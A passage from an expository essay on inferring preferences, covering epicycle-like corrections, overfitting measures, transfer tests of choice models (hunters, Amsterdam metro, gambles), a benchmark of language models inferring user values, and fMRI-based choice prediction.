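where the size of each a is the radius of a circle and each k is its speed and direction. When the speeds are whole-number multiples of one another's common base, this is part of a Fourier series, which mathematicians use to build complicated repeating patterns out of simple ones. It follows that enough epicycles can match any continuous, repeating path of finite length as closely as anyone likes. Hanson even drew a planet with a square orbit. The sides of the square wiggle slightly, but with enough circles the wiggles are narrower than the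 line of the drawing.

This flexibility is a problem for anyone using a good fit as evidence. Suppose an astronomer has watched a comet cross part of the sky. She can extend the observed arc into a closed loop in countless ways, and some set of epicycles reproduces each loop. All these models fit her observations, but they predict different positions for the comet next month.

The Alfonsine Tables, the standard thirteenth-century tables for predicting planetary positions, used a single epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's numbers from more than a thousand years earlier. Gingerich (1975) showed this in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* by recomputing the tables. The daily positions he generated from them for three centuries agreed so closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century,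 that Stoeffler can't have been using extra epicycles. These results contradict a popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system collapsed. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet 40 to 60 of them by the thirteenth century, and the historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that astronomy's complexity had been growing much faster than its accuracy.

The often-repeated claim that Copernicus replaced 80 circles with 34 is also wrong. Gingerich counts 15 circles in Ptolemy's system and 18 in Copernicus's for the planets' motion along the zodiac. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025) suggests that the figure of 80 came from a 1538 system of concentric spheres, which had no epicycles. Historians still disagree about whether astronomy was in crisis before Copernicus (Griffiths re-examines the dispute in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*), but the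 recomputed tables are strong evidence that working astronomers weren't adding more and more epicycles.

Even the epicycles that Ptolemy did use were better than their reputation. The epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are all synchronized with the Sun, because each one reproduces the effect of the Earth's motion. Ptolemy had to build this in separately for each planet, while Copernicus derived it from the single assumption that the Earth moves. Copernicus's predictions were no more accurate, and both systems had errors of up to about 5 degrees for Mars. But his system fixed the relative sizes of the orbits, which Ptolemy could adjust one at a time, so astronomers had less freedom to adjust it to fit their observations.

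When the same correction appears in several places, it may have a common cause that nobody has identified yet. The bias in both the steak and salmon experiments may be a small example.

### Two corrections and one observation

It can be hard to tell an epicycle from a correction that predicts something new. In an invented example, people say in a survey that they would pay $30 for a lamp, but they pay $10 when they buy it. One analyst concludes that survey answers should be divided by three, and another that they are $20 too high. Both rules fit perfectly, and so does taking two thirds of the answer and subtracting $10.

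| Correction | Says $15 | Says $30 | Says $60 | Says $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by three | $5 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Subtract $20 | −$5 | $10 | $40 | $70 |
| Take two thirds, then subtract $10 | $0 | $10 | $30 | $50 |

For a chair that people say is worth $90 to them, the first two rules predict payments of $30 and $70. More surveys about lamps won't show which rule is right, so the analysts need a product with a different stated value, such as a rug at $60. If people pay $20 for the rug, the first rule has correctly predicted a payment it was not designed to fit. If they pay $30, the first two rules are both wrong and the third fits. But an analyst who chose the third rule after seeing what people paid for the rug has used two observations to set two numbers, so she needs the chair to test it.

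Whether the analyst used evidence to build her rule matters more than when she learned of it. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate about prediction, describes a widely held view that evidence counts as a successful prediction if scientists did not consider it when constructing the theory, even if it was already available. Old rug sales could therefore test the lamp rule, provided nobody looked at them while choosing the rule.

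Knowing why people overstate would help as well. Dividing by three is right if a hypothetical dollar feels like only a third of a real one, while subtracting $20 is right if people add that much to impress the interviewer. To test this, the analysts could repeat the survey anonymously. The answer for the lamp should fall to about $10 if people were trying to impress someone, and stay at $30 if hypothetical dollars feel unreal. Knowing the reason would also show where the correction stops applying. For example, a wish to look generous would inflate answers about donations more than answers about lamps.

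In a combined model, the first two rules correspond to corrections in different places. Subtracting $20 is like adding a constant that makes buying look more attractive in the survey, then dropping it for the forecast. Dividing by three is like letting cost weigh three times as much in real purchases as in the survey. The scale parameter can't make either correction, because it doesn't change the implied dollar values.

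### Fitting the noise

Suppose the analyst now has stated and actual prices for twenty products. If she uses a separate discount for each product, she will match all twenty payments exactly, but she will have no prediction for a twenty-first. A single discount will be slightly off for most of the products, but she can apply it to a new one, and random errors in the twenty payments will partly cancel out when she estimates it. The separate discounts overfit, meaning that they reproduce the random errors in the sample along with any real pattern.

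The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how much of a model's fit will be lost on new data. Under certain conditions, the log-likelihood of a fitted model is too high, on average, by about one unit for each number that the analyst adjusted. An estimate of its success on new data of the same kind and size is therefore

log L − k

where log L is the best log-likelihood the model can achieve and k is how many numbers were free to vary. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this result to explain why scientists should care about simplicity at all. A correction that adds one adjustable number has to improve the log-likelihood by more than one unit to be worth having. The same reasoning can favour a unified model. If one set of tastes explains both survey answers and purchases almost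 as well as two sets do, the single set should predict better, because it has fewer numbers to fit to noise.

In the Japanese rail study, the separate models for real trips and survey answers had a total log-likelihood of −420.43 with 13 coefficients, which gives a score of −433.43. The combined model had −427.59 with 10 coefficients, for a score of −437.59. The separate models score about four units higher, so by this standard it would have been better to let tastes differ between the two sources. The lead is fragile, because the combined model would score higher if the travellers' repeated answers inflated the difference in fit by a factor of 2.4 or more.

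Akaike's formula estimates accuracy on more data of the same kind. A rule that predicts snow from cloud in Armstrong's town would rightly score well, but the score wouldn't show that the rule could fail when clouds bring rain. The test is still useful because a correction that fails on new answers to the same survey is unlikely to succeed in a new city. But an analyst who wants to forecast under new conditions needs to know more than whether the model has overfitted.

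### How much a model rules out

Counting adjustable numbers is also a crude way to measure flexibility, because one number in the right place can bend a model a long way. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure flexibility directly by fitting a model to made-up data. They generate random behaviour that obeys a few basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and compare the model's error with that of a naive rule:

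δ = smallest error the model can achieve / error of the naive rule

The average of δ over many made-up data sets is the model's restrictiveness. A score near 0 means the model can fit almost anything, and a score near 1 means it usually does no better than the naive rule. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves on real data. (This is unrelated to the completeness of a preference ordering.) An analyst should want both scores to be high, because such a model fits what people do and would not have fitted most of what they might have done instead.

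Fudenberg and colleagues applied these measures to prospect theory, which includes the claim that people give small probabilities too much weight. The data were the average sums of money that people considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. A version of the theory with only three adjustable numbers fitted the real answers almost as well as any model could. But it also fitted the made-up answers quite well, so its success with the real answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Dropping one of the three numbers made the model substantially more restrictive and only slightly less accurate.

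They also studied first moves in 466 simple games, using a model in which players think only a limited number of steps ahead. The model fitted most made-up behaviour badly but real behaviour much better, so it seems to have captured something true about how people play.

A combined model with a constant for every option can fit any market shares, which is why the rail model could reproduce current ridership whatever its weights on time and cost. The model is restricted by its assumption that survey answers and real choices reflect the same tastes. With ten shared attributes, a single scale parameter has to bring ten survey weights into line with ten real ones, which can fail in many ways. When it fails, the analyst may be tempted to let the weight on cost differ between the sources, then the weight on time, and so on. Each change improves the fit, but if she lets every weight differ, she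 has two separate models instead of a combined one.

Flexibility matters less when earlier research has settled a theory's adjustable numbers. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) scores theories using numbers drawn from the range that previous studies support, rather than fitting them to the test data. On lotteries over gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept only 3%, so nearly all its apparent success depended on fitting it to the test data.

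The same exercise would be useful for hypothetical bias. An analyst could take a correction from earlier surveys, apply it unadjusted to a new product, and see how accurate it remains. A universal ratio would probably do badly because the bias varies so much between fields.

### Corrections that change behaviour

A correction can pass every test on past data and then fail because someone starts using it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this problem for the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might hope to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But if the pattern arose because inflation caught workers and firms by surprise, it will weaken once they expect higher inflation. A new policy gives people reasons to behave differently than they did under the old policy,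 when the data were collected.

Suppose a town council knows that residents who would pay $10 for a park say $30, so it divides all answers by three. The rule is correct when the council adopts it. Then the local newspaper reports it, and one of these residents, who wants the park badly, works out that she must say $90 to be counted at $30. The right divisor for her is now nine. The council could not have learned this from more old surveys, because nobody who answered them knew about the rule.

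Social media platforms face a version of the same problem. If a platform treats replies as a sign that users value a post and ranks posts accordingly, people who want an audience have a reason to provoke replies. A reply may then be weaker evidence of value than it was when researchers measured the connection.

Lucas's remedy was to build models on what stays the same when policy changes, mainly people's tastes and the available technology. Random utility models follow a similar strategy, which let McFadden's team forecast BART ridership before the system opened. On this view, the shared taste coefficients are the most promising part of a combined model and the survey constants are the least, since the constants describe how certain people responded to a certain questionnaire. But tastes may also change with policy, and the experiments with switched photographs show that some change within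 minutes.

Armstrong's worry about unfamiliar conditions is Lucas's critique on a larger scale. A powerful system that acts on a model of what people want would change their surroundings, which would change the behaviour that its designers used to build the model.

### Corrections that turned out to be right

Analysts need not avoid corrections. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling it off course. This looked like an epicycle, since its only purpose was to explain one discrepancy. But it also implied where the new planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the prediction, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein eventually explained the oddity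 with a new theory of gravity. The two proposals were so alike that astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

Some corrections in combined models, like Neptune, can be checked independently. The scale parameter has a plausible mechanism, because a tired respondent guessing at an unfamiliar scenario will answer more erratically than a commuter on her daily route. An analyst can test that mechanism. For example, a clearer questionnaire should raise the parameter while leaving the value of time unchanged. The food experiments that compared hypothetical with real purchases also support the idea that people say yes too easily, and they don't depend on any combined model. There is no such support for a constant that an analyst adds because the forecast was too high and re-estimates in every new study.

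Requiring a theory of values leads to the same difficulty. Armstrong's own theorem implies that any theory of what people want needs assumptions that behaviour can't supply. The theorist may later have to revise those assumptions. Armstrong at first combined a person's preferences by adding them up. He later decided that addition did not suit preferences about what kind of person to be, and gave those a different rule. The new rule may well be an improvement, but it is hard to say what test it has passed that a correction to a combined model has not.

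### Several methods that fail differently

A reader replied to Armstrong's essay that looking for one coherent method might be counterproductive. Revealed preferences, stated preferences and idealised reflection each have weaknesses that the others lack, so a model that draws on all of them should be less vulnerable to any single error. The reader added that for most estimation questions, the average of fifty untrained people's estimates is likely to be more accurate than one expert's forecast.

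Armstrong agreed that the methods fail in different ways, but asked what would count as a failure. In forecasting, people eventually learn what happened and can see that the crowd did better. If three methods disagree about what the smoker wants, no later event shows which one is wrong, and without a theory of what she wants, people can judge only by intuition.

Those intuitions are more useful than Armstrong's reply suggests. He relies on them himself, without a definition of human values, when he says that the White Sox players' performance was a poor guide to what they were trying to do. His reply is stronger for unfamiliar situations, where people may have conflicting intuitions or none, but a theory built from intuitions about familiar cases would be unreliable there too.

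Another advantage of using several methods, even without averaging them, is that disagreement between them can reveal that a situation is new. In Armstrong's town, a resident who owns only a thermometer will call the rainy day sunny. One who also watches the clouds can't tell what is happening, but she knows that something is new and can be careful. The reader's own tentative proposal would use disagreement in this way. A system would act only if a large majority of the methods, applied to several groups of people, favoured the action. The reader conceded that this rule might never let the system act.

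Disagreement between what people say and what they choose is a reliable warning only if the two methods err independently. After the card trick with the photographs, people's words and choices shifted together, so a system that acts only when the two agree would have acted.

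## How well the models predict under new conditions

Researchers could settle much of the argument about epicycles by fitting a model in one set of conditions and checking its predictions in another, but they seldom do. In *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, Parady, Ory and Walker (2020) reviewed 226 transport studies published between 2014 and 2018. They found that 92% reported how well a model fitted its own data, and 65% drew conclusions relevant to policy, such as how much travellers value their time. Only 18% checked the model's predictions against other data, and 4%, or about nine studies, used data from a different place, time or method of collection.

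The problem extends beyond transport. Haghani and colleagues collected similar complaints from other researchers who study hypothetical choices. Most tests compare one experiment with another, and few observe people who don't know they are in a study. It is also hard to find a real market where people weigh the same attributes as in the survey.

### Held-out samples and new conditions

Researchers usually test a model by fitting it to most of the data and predicting the rest. Parady (2020), in *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, calls success on this test reproducibility. He distinguishes it from transferability, which means that the model still predicts well for a different but related population, or for data collected in a different way.

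A held-out sample comes from the same conditions as the rest of the data, so it can't distinguish between models that disagree only about new conditions. In the earlier example of bus fares and travel times, the two sets of weights would do equally well on held-out passengers, and only a new kind of service could show which was right. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)* (2017) therefore recommends a stricter test, on data collected after someone has changed the thing the model is about, such as the fare.

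### Where the hunters went

The most direct comparison of stated, revealed and combined models is a study of moose hunters in Saskatchewan. Haener, Boxall and Adamowicz (2001), in *Modeling Recreation Site Choice*, had records of the trips that 315 hunters took to 11 zones in 1993. They set aside 157 hunters, who had taken 336 trips, and fitted a model to the trips of the rest. They also had two surveys of hypothetical choices. One was a mail survey of Saskatchewan hunters, which probably included some of those they had set aside. Researchers ran the other in person in Alberta, at eight meetings of 20 to 55 hunters.

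Haener and colleagues fitted models to the real trips, to each survey, and to each survey combined with the real trips. They used every model to predict where the 157 hunters had gone. The table shows results from the 2000 working version of the paper, for models that let urban and rural hunters respond differently to travel costs. The chi-squared statistic gives more weight to errors in zones that few hunters visited, and lower values mean better predictions.

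| Data used to fit the model | Trips put in the wrong zone | Chi-squared | Correlation with individual hunters' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trips | 17% | 57 | 0.52 |
| Mail survey, Saskatchewan | 29% | 349 | 0.35 |
| In-person survey, Alberta | 16% | 216 | 0.52 |
| Real trips and mail survey | 28% | 170 | 0.35 |
| Real trips and in-person survey | 15% | 41 | 0.51 |

Adding the Alberta survey to the real trips slightly improved the predictions of where hunters went, while adding the mail survey made them much worse. The model that combined the mail survey with the real trips was nearly the same as the survey model with less noise, because there were 4,080 survey answers and only a few hundred real trips. The estimated weight on travel cost was −2.16 in the real trips, −0.46 in the mail survey and −0.78 in the combined model. Multiplying −0.78 by the scale parameter of 0.62 gives −0.48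 for the survey answers, almost the same as in the survey alone.

The same was true of the Alberta survey, but its trade-offs were good enough to use. The real trips mostly helped by correcting the scale. People choose less predictably in surveys, so a model fitted only to the survey spreads trips too evenly over the zones. It predicted about 20 trips to a zone where the hunters took two, while the combined model predicted about six. The scale parameter improved predictions for hunters whose trips the researchers had not used to estimate it.

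The likelihood-ratio test of shared tastes would have been some warning about the mail survey, but it rejects shared tastes for both surveys, including the combination that predicted well. The log-likelihoods that Haener and colleagues report imply a statistic of 53 for the mail survey, against a 5% threshold of about 13, and 17 for the Alberta survey, against a threshold of about 9. Discarding every combined model that failed the test would have eliminated one of the best models in the study.

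Haener and colleagues think the Alberta answers were better because researchers at the meetings could explain the survey and answer questions. This is plausible, but the two surveys also covered different provinces and slightly different attributes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of meeting in person.

The model of real trips was tested only on a held-out sample from the same zones in the same year. The model based on the Alberta survey faced a harder test, because the survey came from another province and asked about hypothetical choices. But nobody had built a road or logged a forest between fitting the models and testing them. Haener and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well such models predict responses to real changes.

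Other comparisons are less informative. Russell Blamey and colleagues found that a model of real toilet-paper purchases predicted better than one fitted to survey answers, but they tested both on the purchases they had used to fit the first. In health research announced in ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), hypothetical choices predicted real decisions about flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening. Both services already existed, so the research tested whether people do what they say, not whether a model can predict demand for something new.

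### A new metro line

In July 2018, Amsterdam opened a metro line under its historic centre and rerouted many of its buses and trams. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2023) fitted a model to about 382,000 morning journeys made before the opening and used it to predict the routes of about 563,000 journeys made afterwards. The data came from passengers' smart cards, so they covered only revealed preferences.

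When Dixit and colleagues fitted the same model to the later journeys, most of the weights were different, but the old weights predicted those journeys about as well as the new ones. The predicted shares of bus, tram and metro were close to the actual shares, though predictions for particular routes and stretches of line were less accurate.

A model's weights can change without spoiling its predictions, for at least two reasons. With hundreds of thousands of journeys, an analyst can detect changes too small to matter. Several weights can also change in ways that cancel out, as the weights on fares and travel times could in the bus example. A planner could have used the old model to forecast passenger numbers, but should have been more careful about using it to measure exactly how much people dislike changing trains.

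The test was easier than a real forecast in three ways. Amsterdam already had metro lines, so passengers knew what a metro was like. The model took each passenger's start and destination as given and predicted only the route. The researchers also took the list of possible routes from the journeys people made after the opening, whereas a planner working beforehand would have had to guess which routes passengers would consider. McFadden's forecast for BART was harder in these respects, because his team had to predict how many commuters would use trains that were not yet running.

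Dixit and colleagues also tried two changes to the model. Giving a minute on a bus, a tram and a metro the same weight made the predictions much worse. Adding a correction for overlapping routes improved the fit to the earlier journeys but did not clearly improve the predictions for the later ones. Of the features in these studies, this correction comes closest to one that only helps a model fit past data, although transport researchers had a good theoretical reason for including it.

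### Trips longer and shorter than the data

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Combine and conquer*, tested several kinds of model on trips outside the range of distances used to fit them. The latest version of their study, from April 2026, uses two sets of revealed-preference data and no surveys of hypothetical choices. One set contains 10,990 trips by 415 people, mostly in Yorkshire, whom researchers tracked by GPS for two weeks, and the other contains 80,943 trips in London.

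The researchers sorted each set of trips by distance into ten equal groups and fitted the models to the middle six. These trips were about 2 to 12 kilometres long in Yorkshire and about 1 to 7 kilometres in London. They kept the shortest and longest tenths for testing. The longest trips ran from about 20 to 106 kilometres in Yorkshire, where they included journeys between cities, and from 11 to 40 kilometres in London.

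They compared four kinds of model. One was a logit model, which in Yorkshire grouped related options such as bus and train. Another was decision field theory, a psychological model in which preferences change while a person considers the options. The other two were machine-learning methods: a neural network, and a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

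On trips of the lengths used for fitting, machine learning predicted best. The neural network improved on the logit model's log-likelihood by about 11% in Yorkshire, and the decision trees did so by about 9% in London. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the models were tested on new travellers making trips of every length. In Yorkshire, the four models were within 3% of one another. In London, the decision trees fell from first to last, about 2% behind the logit model, and decision field theory narrowly beat the neural network.

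Models based on a theory of choice did not always predict better far from the data. The logit model did well on the shortest trips in both places. On the longest trips, both machine-learning methods did comparatively well, and the logit model became much less accurate in London. In an earlier version of the study, the neural network usually lost its advantage over a simple logit model at distances it had not been fitted to.

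Hess and van Cranenburgh propose averaging the models, with weights that depend on trip distance. They fitted each model to the middle six groups, then used the groups on either side to learn how much weight to give each model as trips became shorter or longer. Machine learning received nearly all the weight at the distances used to fit the models, and the other models received more elsewhere. For short trips in London, the logit model received more than 80% of the weight.

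Over all the test trips, the model average improved on the best single model's log-likelihood by about 5% in Yorkshire and 3% in London. The gain was small on just the shortest and longest trips. In London, the model average gave the way people actually travelled a typical probability of about 56%, compared with 55% for the best single model. In Yorkshire, both figures were about 78%.

This gives some support to the reader who told Armstrong that several methods with different weaknesses should do better than one. But the models all used the same kind of evidence. The researchers also had a record of how people actually travelled, which let them learn the weights, and no such record exists of what the smoker truly wants.

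Longer trips are also only a mild change in conditions. The researchers did not test new ways of travelling, other cities or later years, and they warn that testing on extreme distances may favour simpler models, which often extrapolate more smoothly.

### New gambles and new people

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, found a clearer advantage for economic theory. They compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two machine-learning methods, using answers collected from 44 groups of people who had said what sum of money they valued as much as a given gamble.

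When fitted and tested on the same group, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The lead was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The ranking changed when the models were fitted to one group and used to predict another. In bad cases, near the 95th percentile of errors, the machine-learning methods' errors were about twice as large as those of the economic theories.

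Andrews and colleagues tested whether the machine-learning methods had failed because they had learned the quirks of one group of people. They used a study in which people in 30 countries had considered almost the same 28 gambles. The methods predicted about equally well from one country to another, which suggests that such quirks were not the problem. The researchers then split the data by gamble, so that a model fitted to people's answers about one gamble had to predict their answers about others. In this test, the economic theories had an even larger advantage than in the original comparison.

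Unfamiliar gambles hurt the predictions more than unfamiliar people did. This makes sense because a random forest predicts an average of answers in the data it was fitted to. If none of those answers was above $50, it can't predict more than $50 for any gamble, even a 50% chance of $1,000. Prospect theory calculates a value from the prizes and their probabilities, so it can give a sensible answer for prizes that weren't in the data. Prospect theory's advantage narrowed when the researchers fitted the models to three groups instead of one, probably because the larger data sets contained more kinds of gamble.

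Prospect theory extrapolated well even though it can fit a great deal of made-up behaviour. Andrews and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Michael Gechter and colleagues, in which economic models produced better recommendations than machine learning for cash-transfer programmes in new settings.

Predictions for new people can still fail when a measure works in one place but not another. Armin Falk and colleagues looked for survey questions that predicted how German students behaved in experiments with real money, then used similar questions in surveys around the world. In 2020 Michal Bauer, Julie Chytilová and Edward Miguel tested the questions on people with low incomes in Nairobi. Hypothetical versions of the experimental tasks, such as choosing between money now and more money later, still predicted how patient, risk-taking and altruistic people were with real money. People's ratings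 of themselves, such as how willing they were to take risks, did not predict their choices.

In Basel and Berlin, by contrast, self-ratings were among the most stable measures over six months. People may judge themselves against those around them, so a 7 out of 10 for willingness to take risks could mean different things in Berlin and Nairobi even if people in each city give the same rating for years. This is less likely with a hypothetical task, because everyone chooses between definite amounts. The researchers compared the Kenyan self-ratings with experimental tasks, which agreed poorly with other measures of risk-taking in Europe too, so the results don't show that the self-ratings were wrong about people's lives.

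### A value and a surface feature

Suppose a woman keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain her treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. To choose a surgeon for her, an assistant has to infer which of these facts mattered to her. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on this problem.

Each test began with examples of a user's choices between AI systems, in which a value always coincided with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always choose a system that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the surface features, so that the system that avoided harm now used informal language, and asked the model which system the user would choose.

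The nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, although guessing would have produced 50%. Seeing 40 examples instead of five made no real difference. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

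The 70% of answers that followed the surface feature were not clearly mistakes, because the examples fitted both explanations perfectly and some people do care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction based on the value is not always the reasonable one. The results also don't show that people would have done better, because none of their three studies with human participants gave people the task the models were given.

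More examples didn't help because every example had the same ambiguity, as with fares and travel times that always move together. A statement from the user can resolve it. When the researchers told the models which value a user preferred, the models picked the matching option very accurately. The researchers knew this information was true because they had invented the user. But if the woman's account of why she chose her doctors is even roughly honest, one sentence from her could be more useful than data on 40 more appointments.

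### What carries over

The models' estimates of trade-offs carried over to new conditions better than their constants did. How hunters in Alberta weighed moose, crowding and travel helped predict trips in Saskatchewan, and weights estimated in Amsterdam before the metro opened still predicted journeys afterwards. When transport analysts apply a model in a new city or a later year, they often re-estimate the constants and the scale for the new setting. Dixit and colleagues describe this as an accepted way to allow for unmeasured influences. It is sensible if local data exist, but a planner has none for a train line that hasn't opened.

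In a Toronto study that Dixit and colleagues cite, the weights on service features, such as travel time, carried over better than the weights on cost. An error in the cost weight will distort every dollar value in the model, even if the other weights are right.

The epicycle charge is therefore right about constants that analysts have to estimate again in each new place. It is also right that merging data can do harm, since adding the mail survey spoiled a good model of the hunters' real trips. But when the survey was good, the combined model predicted slightly better than one based on real trips alone, and most of its improvement over the Alberta survey came from a single correction, the scale parameter. That correction also worked on the hunters whom the researchers had set aside, which should not have happened if combined models were nothing but epicycles.

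None of the later tests of new conditions used a combined model, so it is still unclear how well combined models would predict what people choose after a real change in their circumstances. The results for gambles suggest that the further an analyst extrapolates, the more the prediction depends on having the right theory of choice. This makes Armstrong's demand for a better theory more reasonable, but it also makes it harder to know when a theory is good enough. The logit model had trouble extrapolating from short trips across London to long ones, and a model of what people would want in a world without poverty would have to extrapolate much further.

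## Predicting choices from brain activity

Analysts who want to know what people would choose under new conditions usually have no real choices to study, so they ask people. Some economists and neuroscientists have instead shown people options inside a brain scanner and used the brain's response to predict what they would choose. Worley's proposal to look for values in the brain would presumably need a method like this, although Worley wants to find the values themselves and most of these researchers only want good predictions.

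### From scan to prediction

Most of this work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. When neurons in one part of the brain become more active, blood carrying fresh oxygen flows to them. Blood's magnetic properties vary with how much oxygen it carries, so the scanner can measure blood oxygen, and researchers infer neural activity from that. The image is made up of cubes called voxels, often about 3 millimetres across, each covering hundreds of thousands of neurons. The blood response lags neural activity by 6 to 10 seconds, according to *The Neuroscience of Marketing*.

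Researchers first show a person a series of options without asking her to choose, and record her brain's response to each one. Later they observe some of her real choices and fit a model that relates those choices to the recorded responses. They then use the model to predict choices for options or people left out of the fitting.

The model can be an ordinary logit, with brain activity in place of price and travel time. If a_v is the activity in voxel v when a person sees snack A, and b_v is the activity when she sees snack B, then

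P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[g₀ + Σ_v g_v(a_v − b_v)]))

The weights g_v replace taste coefficients, but they do not describe tastes. A large weight means only that activity in that voxel helped predict choices in the data.

*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) calls the general strategy non-choice revealed preference. Researchers can use anything they measure while a person is not making a real choice, including survey answers, pupil size and brain scans. The measurements don't have to be accurate, as long as their relationship to real choices stays the same. For example, if people always said they would pay exactly twice what they do pay, their answers would predict their payments perfectly.

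Economists would most like to use the method for choices they may never observe, such as what people would pay to keep a coastline pristine. Critics object that nobody could check whether the relationship between brain activity and choice still held in those cases. Smith and colleagues answer that any extrapolation has this problem, and that researchers can reasonably trust a relationship that has held across many kinds of choice, including some similar to the one in question. This is a good answer in principle, but their experiment covered only snacks.

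### A hundred snacks

The researchers scanned 35 people who had not eaten for four hours. Each person looked at pictures of 100 snacks three times, for just under three seconds at a time. They knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one snack at the end, which gave them a reason to pay attention, but they did not know they would later choose between snacks. Eight people moved their heads too much for their scans to be usable, leaving 27.

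After the scan, participants chose between pairs of snacks, knowing that they might have to eat one of their choices. Finally, they rated how much they liked each snack on a scale from −3 to 3.

Overfitting was a serious danger, because each person's scan covered about 45,000 voxels and the researchers had only 48 choices to fit at a time. Any 48 voxels with independent activity could have reproduced those choices perfectly. The researchers therefore penalised large weights, choosing the weights that maximised

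average log-likelihood − λ Σ_v |g_v|

where a larger λ means a heavier penalty. This form of penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the fitted models kept only about 21 voxels on average.

Even so, the first ten participants' results were misleading. These people had chosen from 200 random pairs, so most snacks appeared in several pairs, and the models predicted well over 80% of the held-out choices. Smith and colleagues thought this accuracy was implausibly high, and worked out the cause. Among 45,000 voxels, nearly every snack will have one that happened to respond only to it, and a model can use that voxel to identify the snack. If someone chose crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins, the model can then predict that she will choose crisps over raisins without any information about how her brain values them. For the other 17 participants, each snack appeared in only one pair, so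 every prediction was about two snacks that were new to the model, and accuracy fell to 61%.

The table shows the main results. Guessing would be right half the time in each test.

| What the model predicted | People | Correct | Accuracy the model expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices between new snacks | 17 | 61.3% | 72.7% |
| Whether a group's average rating of a new snack was above the median | 27 | 73% | 79% |
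| The same, for a group not used to fit the model | 14 to fit, 13 to test | 60.3% | 79.7% |

Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. It was significantly better than chance for nine of the 17 people, who averaged 68%, while the other eight averaged 54%. Smith and colleagues conclude that their method works for about half of people and fails for the rest, but luck could have produced much of this split. With 50 predictions per person, a model has to get about 32 right to beat chance at the 5% level. If the method had been equally good for everyone, with a true accuracy of 61.3%, about seven people would have reached 32 by luck, and they would have averaged about 68%.

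The evidence is better that the two groups really differed in how the models' confidence related to their accuracy. For the nine people, predictions made with ten percentage points more confidence were right about eight points more often. For the other eight, more confident predictions were no more likely to be right. The researchers could not explain this difference by attention, head movement or how strongly people felt about the snacks.

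Groups were easier to predict because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual scans. But the group models predicted ratings, which are stated preferences, rather than predicting choices. Accuracy fell from 73% to 60% when the researchers applied a model to new people. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller groups, since an average over 14 people is noisier than one over 27.

The participants' own ratings matched their choices far better than the scans did. People chose the snack they rated higher between 85% and 90% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because they gave the ratings after choosing and may have wanted to look consistent. The experiment shows that a scan contains some information about what a person will choose. But the researchers did not test whether scans improved predictions based on ratings, so a questionnaire may provide all of that information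 and more.

### Scans without real choices

This approach works only if the brain responds to the value of things even when people aren't asked to judge it, and there is some evidence that it does. Smith and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Maël Lebreton and colleagues asked people to judge the age of paintings, faces and houses. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, correlated with how the same people rated those items in a separate task.

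Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2011) found that activity in the same two areas correlated with value in both real and hypothetical choices. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to scan people considering options that don't exist yet. But if the brain responds similarly to hypothetical and real purchases, a scan may not reveal when someone is exaggerating how much they want something.

Ifat Levy and colleagues (2011) came closer to predicting real choices from passive viewing. They first had participants decide whether to play lotteries, which let them find the areas that tracked value in each person's brain. Participants then looked at 20 items, including DVDs, CDs and stationery, while the scanner recorded activity in those areas. Afterwards, they chose between every possible pair of items, twice. The viewing was not entirely passive, because every few pictures the researchers asked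 participants to make a purchase decision about one of the items. Smith and colleagues point out that this may have led people to treat the whole task as shopping.

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed these data. People chose the item that had produced more brain activity 56% of the time overall, and 83% of the time when the two items were furthest apart in the ranking. They changed their minds on only 9.3% of pairs, so a perfect ranking of the items could have predicted about 95% of choices, and inconsistency does not explain the low overall figure. Brain activity explained the choices barely as well as the items' prices and quality ratings did, though combining the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

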